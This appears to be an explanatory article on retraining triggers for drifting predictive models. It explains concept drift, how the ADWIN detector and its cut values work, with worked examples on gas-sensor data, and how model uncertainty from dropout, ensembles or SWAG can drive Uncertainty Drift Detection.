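# Drift detectors such as ADWIN and model uncertainty as triggers for retraining

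## What has to be decided when a deployed model starts to go out of date?

A predictive model learns from past data how outcomes depend on inputs. When the process behind the data changes, the model's predictions on new cases get worse, and someone has to decide when to retrain it. A *retraining trigger* is a rule for deciding, at each moment, whether to retrain. Some triggers follow a fixed schedule. Others run a statistical test on the model's recent errors and retrain when the error rate has changed; ADWIN (adaptive windowing) is a popular test for this. A third kind uses uncertainty, which can mean either how uncertain each prediction is or a forecast of the model's future accuracy with error bars.

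Gas detection is one example. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes an experiment in San Diego that exposed 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases (ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene) over 36 months. Each sensor's electrical resistance changes when gas meets its surface. The experimenters reduced each exposure to 128 numbers, eight per sensor, and sorted the 13,910 measurements by date into ten batches. A classifier has to identify the gas from the 128 numbers.

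The sensors change over time. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) distinguishes ageing, in which the sensor's surface slowly reorganises, from poisoning, in which gas from earlier measurements sticks to it. In *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift*, Zheng and Paiva (2021) trained a classifier on the first two months of the San Diego data without retraining it later, and its accuracy fell substantially in the later batches. More training data helps, but only up to a point. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.85 to 0.89 for classifiers trained on nine of the ten batches and tested on the remaining one. This test is easier than real use because, for most choices of test batch, the training data include measurements taken after it.

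### Kinds of drift

Write X for the inputs (the 128 numbers) and y for the label (the gas). Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define *concept drift* between times t₀ and t₁ as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

p_t₀(X, y) ≠ p_t₁(X, y)

This distribution is the product of p(X) (how often each reading occurs) and p(y|X) (how likely each gas is given a reading). *Real drift* changes p(y|X), so the same reading now points to a different gas. *Virtual drift* changes only p(X). *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that is trained on autumn data and then used in winter. The link between conditions and weather still holds, but the training data included few cases like these, so the model may handle them badly. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept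 Drift* (2023), some authors reserve "concept drift" for real drift and call virtual drift "data drift".

An ageing sensor usually changes both p(X) and p(y|X). The readings shift as a whole, and a reading that used to indicate ethanol may come to indicate acetone. Even with perfect sensors, p(y|X) can change because the mix of gases changes. Suppose that toluene and acetone are equally likely to produce some ambiguous reading. The first batch holds 74 toluene and 90 acetone measurements, so if one of these two gases produced the reading, the chance that it was toluene is 74/164, or 45%. The third, fourth and fifth batches contain no toluene, so the chance drops to zero. In the sixth it is back at 48%.

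Drifts also differ in their timing. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes each drift by the points where it starts and ends. In an *abrupt* drift the two points coincide, as when a technician replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. In a *gradual* drift old and new conditions coexist for a while, and the new ones become more frequent. In an *incremental* drift conditions pass through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. Experimenters do not always distinguish incremental from gradual drift. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), for example, simulates "gradual" drift by blending the old labelling rule smoothly into the new one. *Recurring* drift brings back earlier conditions, as the seasons do. A single odd reading is an outlier and does not call for retraining.

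Not every drift calls for retraining. Dasari found that 190 of the 428 input features in a fraud-detection data set of 590,000 transactions had shifted between the earlier and the later part, yet the model's performance suffered inconsistently or not at all. Retraining can also do harm. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes drift from data corruption, in which an upstream fault alters the recorded inputs but the relation the model should learn stays the same. A loose cable on a gas sensor, for example, raises the error rate much as real drift does, and a model retrained on the faulty readings learns to fit the errors they contain.

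### What labels and retraining cost

Nobody can count a model's errors without the true labels, and these often come late. Gama and colleagues give the example of credit scoring, where a model may predict bankruptcy within a year and the lender has to wait out the year to see whether it was right. Labels can also cost money. *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty* (Baier, Schlör and colleagues, 2021) describes a production line where a model replaces manual quality control, so the factory has to put the human inspectors back to work to get labels. These delays and costs are to some extent unavoidable, since there is little need for a prediction where the true answer is cheap and immediate.

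Sadeghian and colleagues distinguish between monitoring signals that are delayed by late labels and signals that are current. If labels arrive τ steps late, an error rate computed at time t covers only predictions up to t − τ. Anything computed from the inputs alone is current. So is the model's uncertainty about a prediction, which is the main practical argument for monitoring it.

Monitoring uncertainty reduces the labels needed to detect drift, but not those needed for retraining. Baier and colleagues assume that experts will supply fresh labels on request after an alarm. That assumption fails for many sensors in the field. Zheng and Paiva assume that true labels are unavailable after the initial calibration, and they conclude that methods which detect drift from errors have no practical use there. They also tried *self-training*, in which the classifier retrains on its own most confident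 predictions instead of true labels. It did worse on the gas data than no adaptation, apparently because it reinforced its own mistakes. Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, acknowledge that recalibration with labelled samples reliably restores performance, but they consider the need for such samples a severe constraint in real use.

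Retraining also takes computing and staff time, and does not take effect at once. In Dasari's simulations, the old model keeps serving predictions while the new one trains and deploys. Training and deployment take up to 520 steps in the main experiments, and the operator can retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times in a synthetic stream of 10,000 steps. The new model may even be worse than the old one.

A common way to put errors and retrainings on one scale is the *cost ratio* ρ (rho), the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of prediction errors. The units vary between studies. Sadeghian and colleagues divide by the cost of a single error, so that, leaving aside the other actions they price, the total to minimise is

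number of errors + ρ × number of retrainings

Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors if its owner never retrains it and 600 if the owner retrains it ten times. If each retraining counts as 20 errors (ρ = 20), the total with retraining is 800, so retraining is better. At ρ = 50 the total is 1,100, so never retraining is better. The two options are equal at ρ = 40. The same trigger on the same data can therefore be excellent for one operator and wasteful for another, depending on ρ.

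These totals depend on three kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* signals a change that did not happen, so the operator pays for labels and retraining that bring little benefit. A *missed change* leaves the outdated model in place. *Detection delay* is the time between a change and its alarm, during which avoidable errors accumulate. Making a detector more sensitive shortens the delay and reduces missed changes, but usually causes more false alarms.

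### Signal, test and decision rule

Every trigger that reacts to data has three parts. The *monitored signal* is the series of numbers that the trigger tracks: errors, uncertainties, input readings or label frequencies. The *statistical test* determines whether that series has changed by more than chance would explain. The *decision rule* specifies what to do with the result. The usual rule is to retrain whenever the test detects a change, but an operator could also require that enough new labels are available, or that the expected saving exceeds the cost of retraining.

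ADWIN is a test. It keeps a window of recent values, lets the window grow and shrink, and raises an alarm when an older and a newer part of it have clearly different means. Three other tests appear often in the same experiments:

- DDM (Drift Detection Method) tracks a model's running error rate and raises an alarm when the rate stands about three standard deviations above its lowest level so far.
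- The Page-Hinkley test adds up how far the values exceed their running mean, less a small tolerance, and raises an alarm when the sum has climbed a set distance above its minimum.
- KSWIN applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions and not only means, to older and newer values in a sliding window.

A drift detector can monitor a model's uncertainty. Uncertainty Drift Detection (UDD), by Baier and colleagues, passes the model's uncertainty about each prediction to ADWIN and retrains the model on each alarm. They could not have used DDM because it expects a series of right-or-wrong results, whereas ADWIN accepts real-valued numbers.

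"ADWIN against uncertainty" can refer to two different comparisons. The first compares ADWIN run on a model's errors with ADWIN run on its uncertainties. The second compares ADWIN's alarms with retraining decisions based on a forecast. The Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF) makes decisions of this second kind. It predicts the future accuracy of the current model and of a retrained one, with error bars, and retrains when that looks cheaper than waiting.

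| Trigger | Monitored signal | Test | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN on errors | Prediction errors (needs labels) | ADWIN | Retrain on each alarm |
| UDD | Predictive uncertainty (needs no labels) | ADWIN | Retrain on each alarm |
| UPF | Accuracy measured so far (needs labels) | None; a forecast with error bars | Retrain when the forecast makes it look cheaper |
| Periodic retraining | None | None | Retrain at fixed intervals |

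The comparison with forecasts matters because, in Dasari's view, proof that the error distribution has changed is neither necessary nor sufficient for retraining to be worth its cost. The change may be too small to justify retraining, or the budget may be better spent later. A slow decline may also never produce the sharp contrast that a test needs to raise an alarm, even though a new model would have paid for itself long ago.

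### How to score a trigger, and what it has to beat

Researchers usually replay a recorded stream in its original order and evaluate the model by *test-then-train*, or prequential, evaluation. The model predicts each new case and is scored on that prediction before it can train on the case. Ordinary cross-validation would mix past and future cases. For classifiers, the score may be accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions, or the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and accounts for unequal class sizes. Always guessing the most common class gives an MCC of 0, however common that class is. For numerical forecasts, the mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, and its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the outcome.

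Prediction scores measure the whole system rather than just the detector. With artificial data, the experimenter knows when each drift happened and can count false alarms and missed changes and measure delays. Real data rarely includes these times, so prediction quality is the main evidence, and a high score alone does not prove that the trigger started retraining at the right times.

A retraining trigger therefore needs to be compared with simple policies. *Never retraining* shows how much drift worsens the model's predictions, and it can be surprisingly hard to beat. On an air-quality data set, Baier and colleagues obtained an RMSE of 1.170 without any retraining and a worse 1.231 with 14 evenly spaced retrainings. *Periodic retraining* renews the model at fixed intervals, regardless of changes in the data. It needs no detector and no labels for monitoring, and many companies already use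 it, so a more complicated trigger has to improve on it to be worth adopting.

The most informative comparison for a retraining trigger is a *matched-count control*, a policy that retrains exactly as often as the trigger but at evenly spaced or random times. Without this control, a trigger may seem well timed merely because it retrained often and so used more labels. On the gas-sensor data, Baier and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.255 for a neural network that they never retrained, 0.469 with 39 evenly spaced retrainings, and 0.472 with 39 at random times. Retraining thus brought a large improvement even when its timing ignored the data, so a trigger that also retrains 39 times should be judged by how much it improves on the two controls.

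This control isolates the value of timing by matching the trigger's number of retrainings. No operator could run it in practice, because that number is known only once the trigger has finished. Methods that retrain equally often can also need different numbers of labels. ADWIN on errors needs a label for every prediction it monitors, whereas UDD needs labels only after an alarm.

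## How does ADWIN decide that a stream has changed?

A detector that compares recent values with older ones needs a window. With a long window, the detector has accurate averages but responds slowly to change, while with a short one it responds quickly but often mistakes chance fluctuations for change. ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing* (2007), is designed so that the user doesn't have to choose the window's length in advance.

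Bifet and Gavaldà later co-wrote the textbook for MOA, an open-source toolkit for learning from data streams. Its chapter *Dealing with Change* explains that ADWIN drops an old piece of the window only when there is enough evidence that the piece's average differs from that of the rest. The window is therefore the longest recent stretch in which the test finds no change. When the window shrinks, something has probably changed. The window's average estimates the current error rate at any time.

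### The algorithm

The user supplies a confidence parameter δ, between 0 and 1, and a stream of numbers. When ADWIN monitors a classifier's errors, each number is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The basic algorithm works as follows:

1. Add the newest value to the window.
2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁ values, and compute the difference between their averages. Do this for every possible split.
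3. If the difference at any split exceeds a cut value ε, raise an alarm and drop the oldest data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no split exceeds its cut value.

Because ADWIN tries every split, it can look for changes on many timescales at once. A split close to the newest value can reveal a large change that has just happened, and a split near the middle can reveal a smaller one that began long ago.

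ADWIN groups the values into buckets because storing every value and testing every split would be slow. The newest buckets hold one value each, and older ones hold 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each bucket stores only the sum and the variance of its values. When there are too many buckets of one size, ADWIN merges the two oldest into one bucket of the next size. With the common limit of five buckets per size, 4,000 values fit into 43 buckets and a million values into 76, so memory and the time per test grow with the logarithm of the window's length.

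The drawback is that ADWIN can split the window only between buckets. If the error rate changes after 2,000 of 4,000 values, the nearest available split comes after 2,048. The older part includes 48 values from after the change, which have little effect on its average.

### The cut value

The cut has to be large enough that chance rarely exceeds it and small enough that real changes do. Bifet and Gavaldà give two formulas. One rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value:

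ε = √( (1/(2m)) · ln(4/δ′) )

The other also uses the variance of the data:

ε = √( (2/m) · σ² · ln(2/δ′) ) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2/δ′)

The symbols mean the following:

- m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) combines the sizes of the two parts. If they are equal, m is half the size of either. If one is much smaller than the other, m is close to the smaller size, because a precise average on one side cannot make up for a vague one on the other.
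- σ² is the variance of all the values in the window. For errors coded 0 and 1 with an error rate p, it equals p(1 − p).
- δ′ = δ/n, where n = n₀ + n₁ is the length of the window. A window of n values has n − 1 possible splits, and each gives chance another opportunity to cause a false alarm. Dividing δ by n compensates for this.

The Hoeffding cut allows for the largest possible variance, which is 0.25 for values between 0 and 1. At that variance, the square root in the variance-based formula nearly equals the Hoeffding cut. The errors of a model that is usually right have a much smaller variance, so the variance-based cut is usually lower and ADWIN reacts sooner. The variance-based formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for small samples, and the term after the square root guards against this.

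### An error rate that rises from 10% to 20%

Take δ = 0.002 and a window with 500 values from before a change and 500 from after it. The error rate is 10% in the older half and 20% in the newer half, so the difference is 0.10. Then m = 250, and δ′ = 0.002/1,000 = 0.000002. The error rate over the whole window is 15%, which makes σ² = 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Since ln(2/δ′) = ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.82, the variance-based cut is

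√( (2/250) × 0.1275 × 13.82 ) + (2/750) × 13.82 ≈ 0.119 + 0.037 ≈ 0.156

The difference of 0.10 is below the cut, so ADWIN raises no alarm, although the model now makes twice as many errors as before. With 2,000 values on each side, m = 1,000 and ln(2/δ′) ≈ 15.20. The cut falls to about 0.062 + 0.010 = 0.072, so the same difference now exceeds it and ADWIN raises an alarm.

| Values on each side | Difference | Hoeffding cut | Variance-based cut | Alarm |
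|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.156 | No |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.089 | 0.072 | Yes |

ADWIN detects a change sooner when more stable data preceded it. Suppose the observed error rates match the true ones exactly. The variance-based test then needs about 520 new values to detect the rise after 10,000 stable values, about 670 after 2,000, and 1,100 after 1,100. If only 500 values preceded the change, the cut threshold never falls below 0.12, however many new values arrive, so ADWIN detects the rise only if random variation widens the observed difference. A model that drifts soon after monitoring begins may therefore get worse without triggering an alarm.

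Implementations of ADWIN can be more sensitive than these formulas suggest. Menelaus, a Python library of drift detectors, divides δ by ln n instead of n, and a comment in its code attributes to Bifet the claim that this is sufficient in practice. With buckets, the number of splits to test grows logarithmically, but it is still several times larger than ln n. Menelaus would detect the rise from 10% to 20% with about 675 values on each side instead of 1,100. Two programs that both run ADWIN with δ = 0.002 can therefore raise alarms at different times.

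### What remains in the window after an alarm

Some outdated values remain in the window after an alarm. In the case with 2,000 old values and 670 new ones, the difference between the averages has just exceeded the cut, so ADWIN drops its oldest bucket, which holds 512 values. The older part is now smaller, so its average is less certain and the cut rises to about 0.106. The difference of 0.10 is now below the cut, so ADWIN stops shrinking the window, which still holds about 1,490 old values and 670 new ones. If the operator retrains on this window, 69% of the training data comes from before the change.

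ADWIN raises more alarms as new values arrive and strengthen the evidence that the remaining old data differs from them. Menelaus' *Concept Drift Detector Examples* shows this on an artificial data set where drift runs from the 1,000th case to the 1,250th. A simple classifier retrains on ADWIN's window after each alarm. The alarms continue until the window consists mostly of new data, and the classifier's accuracy improves over time. One drift can therefore cause several retrainings, and the earliest may help least.

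Implementations differ in how many buckets they drop at once. Menelaus keeps dropping buckets until no split exceeds its cut threshold. According to MOA's chapter, experiments show slightly fewer false alarms when ADWIN drops at most one bucket for each new value and leaves the rest for later steps.

### What the guarantees cover

Bifet and Gavaldà proved two guarantees for the Hoeffding cut, on the assumption that the values are independent and lie between 0 and 1:

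- *False alarms.* If the true mean has been constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at a given step is at most δ.
- *Detection.* If the true means of the two parts differ by more than 2ε at some split, ADWIN shrinks the window to the newer part, or to less than that, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The limit on false alarms applies to each step, not to the detector's whole run. With δ = 0.002 and a test after each of 10,000 values, the limit would allow up to 20 false alarms on average. In practice there should be far fewer, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose. According to MOA's chapter, this looseness gives the Hoeffding test a low false-alarm rate but a long delay compared with other tests. The chapter suggests that other tests may work better in practice, since they react faster at the same false-alarm rate.

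A guarantee for the whole run requires wider margins of error. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) studies ADWIN in problems where an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs change. It uses margins that widen as the planned number of steps T grows, so that with probability at least 1 − 2/T, ADWIN never shrinks the window without a real change. The paper also shows that, long enough after a change, the error in the window's average falls roughly as 1/√c, where c is the number of steps since the change, so four times as much new data roughly halves the error.

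The detection guarantee is also conservative. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the difference exceeds 2ε only once there are about 6,850 values on each side, whereas the Hoeffding test would typically raise an alarm at about 1,565. A change too small or too recent for the guarantee to cover may still cause an alarm.

Experiments confirm that missed changes can be a bigger problem than false alarms. *What Changed?* (2026) ran ADWIN with default settings on the errors of a logistic model that learned from each new case. The false-alarm rate was 0.18, but ADWIN missed 60% of the drifts on SEA, an artificial stream in which the labelling rule shifts. Detection delays across the experiments ranged from 56 to 5,320 steps. ADWIN still missed 60% of the drifts on SEA when tuned to give no false alarms on streams without drift. A model that keeps learning partly adapts to a drift, so there is a smaller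 rise in errors to detect. Dasari saw this in simulations, where constant updating kept the errors too stable for ADWIN to raise more than about one alarm per run.

### Errors that come in bursts

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. MOA's chapter calls it "admittedly dubious, or patently false" for many streams, because a fault in one component often causes a burst of faults in related ones. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) cites studies that found significant dependence over time in many real streams, though most of the literature assumes none.

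*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) argues that any stream with concept drift must show dependence over time, because recent cases carry information about current conditions and so about the next case. This alone does not undermine ADWIN's guarantees, which allow the distribution to change as long as the values are otherwise independent. Dependence that remains while conditions are stable breaks that assumption and so undermines the guarantees.

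Suppose a model has a steady error rate of 10%, but its errors come in runs of about 11 that start and end at random. Neighbouring values then have a correlation of about 0.9, so the variance of an average over a long stretch is about (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19 times what it would be with independent errors. With 2,000 values on each side, the variance-based cut is 0.062. For independent errors, that is 6.6 standard deviations of the difference between the two averages, so the difference almost never reaches the cut by chance. For errors in runs, it is only 1.5 standard deviations, and the difference exceeds the cut by chance about 13% of the time at this one split. ADWIN tests many splits repeatedly, so false alarms become frequent. Lowering δ makes them rarer but does not restore the guarantee.

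*A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) reports the same problem for a different detector. When the experimenters added autocorrelated noise without adjusting for it, the detector could raise alarms constantly, which made it useless for finding real changes. They tried estimating the larger variance and using it in the test. For strong autocorrelation, they recommend fitting a model that predicts each value from the previous ones and monitoring its prediction errors. Either remedy could be used with ADWIN, but the user would need enough stable data to estimate the correlation.

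### Signals without a fixed upper limit

ADWIN requires values between 0 and 1, which errors coded 0 and 1 satisfy but other signals may not. If the values range from 0 to 10, the user has to make the Hoeffding cut ten times as large or, equivalently, divide the values by 10 first. Otherwise the cut is far too small and the false-alarm guarantee no longer applies.

Some signals have no upper limit, such as the variance a model can report as the uncertainty of a numerical forecast. No rescaling makes Hoeffding's inequality valid for such a signal, and a single extreme value can shift the average of a whole sub-window. The user can cap the values, but ADWIN then cannot detect changes above the cap.

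The variance-based cut adapts only partly to the scale of the data, because σ² changes with the scale but the term (2/(3m)) ln(2/δ′) does not. With 500 values on each side of a split, that term is 0.037 whatever the data. If a model's typical variance quadruples from 0.005 to 0.02, the difference of 0.015 is below 0.037, so ADWIN raises no alarm at that split. A change of units could therefore make ADWIN miss changes it would otherwise detect, or detect changes it would otherwise miss.

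### Why ADWIN finds slow drift late

ADWIN compares averages, and a slow drift leaves little difference between neighbouring stretches of data. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 2,000 values and then rises steadily to 20% over the next 10,000. If ADWIN splits the window near the start of the drift, the newer part includes values from when the error rate had barely risen. If it splits the window later, the older part includes some drifted values, which raise its average.

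If the observed error rates follow the true ones, the variance-based test raises its first alarm about 7,500 values after the drift begins. By then the error rate is 17.5%, and the model has made about 280 more errors than it would have made at 10%. If the rate instead jumps to 20% after the same 2,000 values, the alarm comes after about 670 values and 67 extra errors. The slow drift therefore causes about four times as many extra errors before the alarm, even though it causes fewer per prediction.

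The effect also appears in Dasari's simulations. ADWIN used only 30% of the available retraining budget under gradual drift, even though the model stayed fixed between retrainings and its errors visibly climbed as a result.

### Why ADWIN also raises alarms when errors fall

ADWIN raises an alarm when the difference between two averages is large enough, whichever average is higher. Menelaus's implementation takes the absolute value of the difference before comparing it with the cut. With 2,000 values on each side, the cut is 0.072 whether the error rate falls from 20% to 10% or rises from 10% to 20%, so both changes cause an alarm. MOA's chapter gives a one-sided form of the Page-Hinkley test, which raises an alarm only when the average increases.

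A successful retraining lowers the error rate, and if ADWIN's window still holds the old model's errors, that drop can set off another alarm. A rule that retrains on every alarm will then replace a model that has just started to work well. The same can happen when a temporary sensor fault ends.

A simple remedy is to retrain only if the newer average is higher than the older one. ADWIN should still drop the old data when errors fall, because a window full of old, high error rates would hide the next increase. The operator can also empty the window after each retraining, since the old model's errors are a poor guide to the new one's. However, the example with 500 stable values shows that a detector with little history can miss a moderate change, and frequent resets make this more likely.

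### Settings in common libraries

The algorithm in its basic form has one setting, δ. Software libraries add several more, mainly to save time and to avoid tests on very small samples. Menelaus and another Python library, documented in Frouros' *ADWINConfig*, use different names but the same defaults:

| Setting | Name in Menelaus | Name in Frouros | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence parameter δ | delta | delta | 0.002 |
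| Checking interval (values between tests) | new_sample_thresh | clock | 32 |
| Grace period (values needed before any test) | window_size_thresh | min_num_instances | 10 |
| Minimum size of each part | subwindow_size_thresh | min_window_size | 5 |
| Buckets of each size | max_buckets | m | 5 |

The checking interval saves most of the computing time and delays an alarm by at most 31 values. It also leaves fewer chances for false alarms. Over 10,000 values, ADWIN runs 312 tests instead of 10,000, so the guarantee for the Hoeffding cut allows 0.6 false alarms on average instead of 20.

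The documentation page *ADWIN* for CapyMOA, a Python interface to MOA, has an example that shows the effect of the interval. The stream consists of 999 random zeros and ones followed by whole numbers from 4 to 7, and δ is 0.001. ADWIN raises two alarms for the same change, at the 1,024th and 1,056th values. Both positions are multiples of 32. The values far above 1 are not rescaled before ADWIN receives them. This does no harm here because the change is so large, but a user who does the same with a noisier signal loses the guarantee.

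The grace period and the minimum size of each part hardly matter for errors coded 0 and 1 at the default δ. The difference between two error rates cannot exceed 1, and the variance-based cut stays above 1 until about a dozen wrong predictions have arrived, even if a model goes from always right to always wrong. ADWIN therefore cannot detect the change before then. The minimums matter more for signals on a larger scale, where a handful of values can make the difference between means exceed the cut.

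More buckets of each size give ADWIN more places to split the window, but they use more memory and time. Users can also cap the window's length, which MOA's chapter recommends so that memory use does not keep growing on a stable stream. A cap can make small changes harder to detect, though.

### Faster variants

Several groups have tried to make ADWIN faster. In *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing*, Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues (2018) found that the original program spends about 98% of its running time testing splits. They made it five times faster on average by storing the buckets more efficiently. Their *Half-Cut* version, which tests half of the splits on each of two processor threads, is ten times faster than the original. Their *Optimistic* version, which is 274 times faster than the original, adds new values to the window while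 another thread tests a copy of it. If the test finds a change, the program replaces the window with the shortened copy and adds the values that arrived in the meantime.

Grulich and colleagues measured these speeds on batches of constant values, so their results don't measure how well the variants detect drift. *Half-Cut* tests the same splits as the original, but *Optimistic* can detect a change slightly later because a new value may have to wait for the next copy. The total delay stayed below 15 microseconds in their experiments.

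*Optimizing ADWIN for steady streams* (2022) compared the variants' detection accuracy, speed and memory use on artificial streams with abrupt, gradual, incremental and no drift, and on two real data sets. It also introduced ADWIN++, which drops buckets adaptively to limit the window's size on streams that rarely change. ADWIN++ used about 80% less memory than the original and detected drift sooner, without losing detection accuracy.

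These savings matter for systems that process millions of values per second. A retraining trigger usually monitors far fewer because labels arrive slowly, and the original algorithm needs only 76 buckets for a million values. For most operators, the delay comes from waiting for enough labelled errors, and faster code does not shorten that wait.

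## How is a model's uncertainty turned into a retraining trigger?

An operator can monitor a model's uncertainty without waiting for labels. Whether this works depends on where the uncertainty comes from and how well it tracks errors the operator cannot yet see.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty has at least two sources, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) stress that it is important to distinguish them in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the right model. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but researchers usually treat aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, according to the review *Machine Learning* (2025).

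If toluene and acetone produce a certain sensor reading equally often, no amount of training data will show which gas caused it, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. When an aged sensor produces a reading unlike any in the training data, the uncertainty is epistemic, and labelled examples of such readings would reduce it.

Epistemic uncertainty should rise under drift, because drift often brings inputs that the training data did not cover. Aleatoric uncertainty can rise too, if inputs move into a region where the classes overlap. *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025) trained several networks on detector signals from a physical system at one setting and tested them at others. Both kinds of uncertainty almost always rose as the setting moved away from the original, and epistemic uncertainty was more likely to rise.

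### Entropy and variance

For classifiers, the usual measure is *predictive entropy*, the Shannon entropy of the predicted class probabilities:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The entropy is 0 bits when the model gives one class a probability of 1. It reaches its maximum of log₂ K bits when all K classes are equally likely.

Van Heeswijk's *Machine Learning in a Changing World* describes a security company's classifier that sorts computers into technical, non-technical and server machines. If it predicts probabilities of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95, the entropy is 0.32 bits. If it predicts 0.40, 0.21 and 0.39, the entropy is 1.53 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three classes. For the six gases the maximum is 2.58 bits, so dividing the entropy by 2.58 gives the values between 0 and 1 that ADWIN's guarantees require.

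For numerical forecasts, UDD runs the model several times with random variations and computes the variance of the results:

σ̂² = (1/T) Σ (ŷᵢ − ȳ)²

T is the number of runs, ŷᵢ is the forecast from run i, and ȳ is the average forecast. Suppose five runs forecast benzene concentrations of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11. The average is 10 and the variance is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.4. After the sensors drift, the runs might give 6, 9, 10, 12 and 13, which still average 10 but have a variance of 6.

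Some studies use the standard deviation instead, which in this example rises from 0.63 to 2.45. It has the same units as the forecast, and a few extreme cases distort its average less. For multi-step forecasts, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) averages the standard deviation over the steps.

The variance between runs measures only their disagreement, which is epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the average prediction also includes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. If two networks each give toluene and acetone a probability of 50%, the entropy of their average prediction is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric. If one network gives toluene a probability of 100% and the other gives acetone 100%, the entropy is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

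Researchers average the entropies of the individual networks to get the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, then subtract this from the total to get the epistemic part. For classifiers, UDD monitors the total, so a run of inherently ambiguous readings can trigger a retraining that does little good.

### How to estimate uncertainty, and what it costs

The simplest uncertainty estimate to compute uses the network's ordinary output. A classifier's last layer produces a score for each class, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The entropy of these probabilities is the estimate, and it takes almost no extra computation. But softmax can give one class a high probability even when the input is unfamiliar. In a two-class network, a score difference of 3 gives the likelier class a probability of 95%. If a drifting sensor pushes the difference to 6, the probability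 becomes 99.8%, even if no training example resembled the new input.

*Monte Carlo dropout* runs a network many times on each input, switching off random units each time, and averages the predictions. Dropout is normally used only in training, where it switches off a random share of units at each step so that the network does not depend too much on any of them. According to *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the advantage of Monte Carlo dropout over ensembles is that it requires no change to how the network is trained.

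An *ensemble* consists of several networks that start training from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree where training data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce. Each prediction requires running every network, and the operator has to retrain all of them after an alarm.

*SWAG* (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian) trains only one network but records how its weights move during training. It fits a Gaussian distribution to those weights, draws many sets of weights from it, and averages their predictions. Each set requires another run of the network.

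Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, ran these methods on seven data streams with ADWIN as the detector. The times below cover the whole experiment, including training and retraining:

| Method | Network runs per prediction | Extra work in training | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax | 1 | None | 6,821 s |
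| Monte Carlo dropout | 100 | None, if the network already uses dropout | 7,339 s |
| Ensemble | 3 | Train three networks | 15,653 s |
| SWAG | 100 | Record the weights and fit the Gaussian | 9,036 s |

Monte Carlo dropout added only 8% to the total time, even with 100 runs per prediction. These networks had at most five layers, so each run took little computation. For a large network that makes many predictions between retrainings, 100 runs could take nearly 100 times as much computation as one. *Defensive Perception* (2023) reduces the computation for video by making only one dropout run per frame, in addition to the ordinary run that produces the prediction.

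SWAG had the best *calibration*, meaning that its confidence came closest to its accuracy, but Winter and colleagues found that this did not make it better at detecting drift. One likely reason is that detectors respond to changes in uncertainty, and the relative change stays the same if a model understates its uncertainty by the same factor before and after a drift.

### Uncertainty Drift Detection step by step

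UDD combines these estimates with ADWIN. Baier and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout, but the algorithm accepts other estimates too:

1. Train a network on labelled data. In the experiments, this was the first 5% of the stream.
2. For each new input, run the network 50 times for a classification or 100 times for a numerical forecast, and use the average as the prediction.
3. Compute the entropy or variance.
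4. Add this value to ADWIN's window.
5. If ADWIN raises an alarm, buy labels for the most recent inputs, equal in number to 1% of the stream. Retrain the network on these and the original training data, then return to step 2.

For the San Diego gas data, 1% of the stream is 139 measurements. Each alarm requires more labels, and the 39 retrainings there would require them for up to 39% of the stream. This is still far less than ADWIN on errors, which requires labels for the whole stream.

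Baier and colleagues keep the original training data so that the network has enough examples to generalise from. After a real drift, however, some old labels no longer fit current conditions, and the old examples outnumber the new ones by five to one. The published algorithm adds only the latest batch to the original data, so labels obtained after earlier alarms do not accumulate in the training set.

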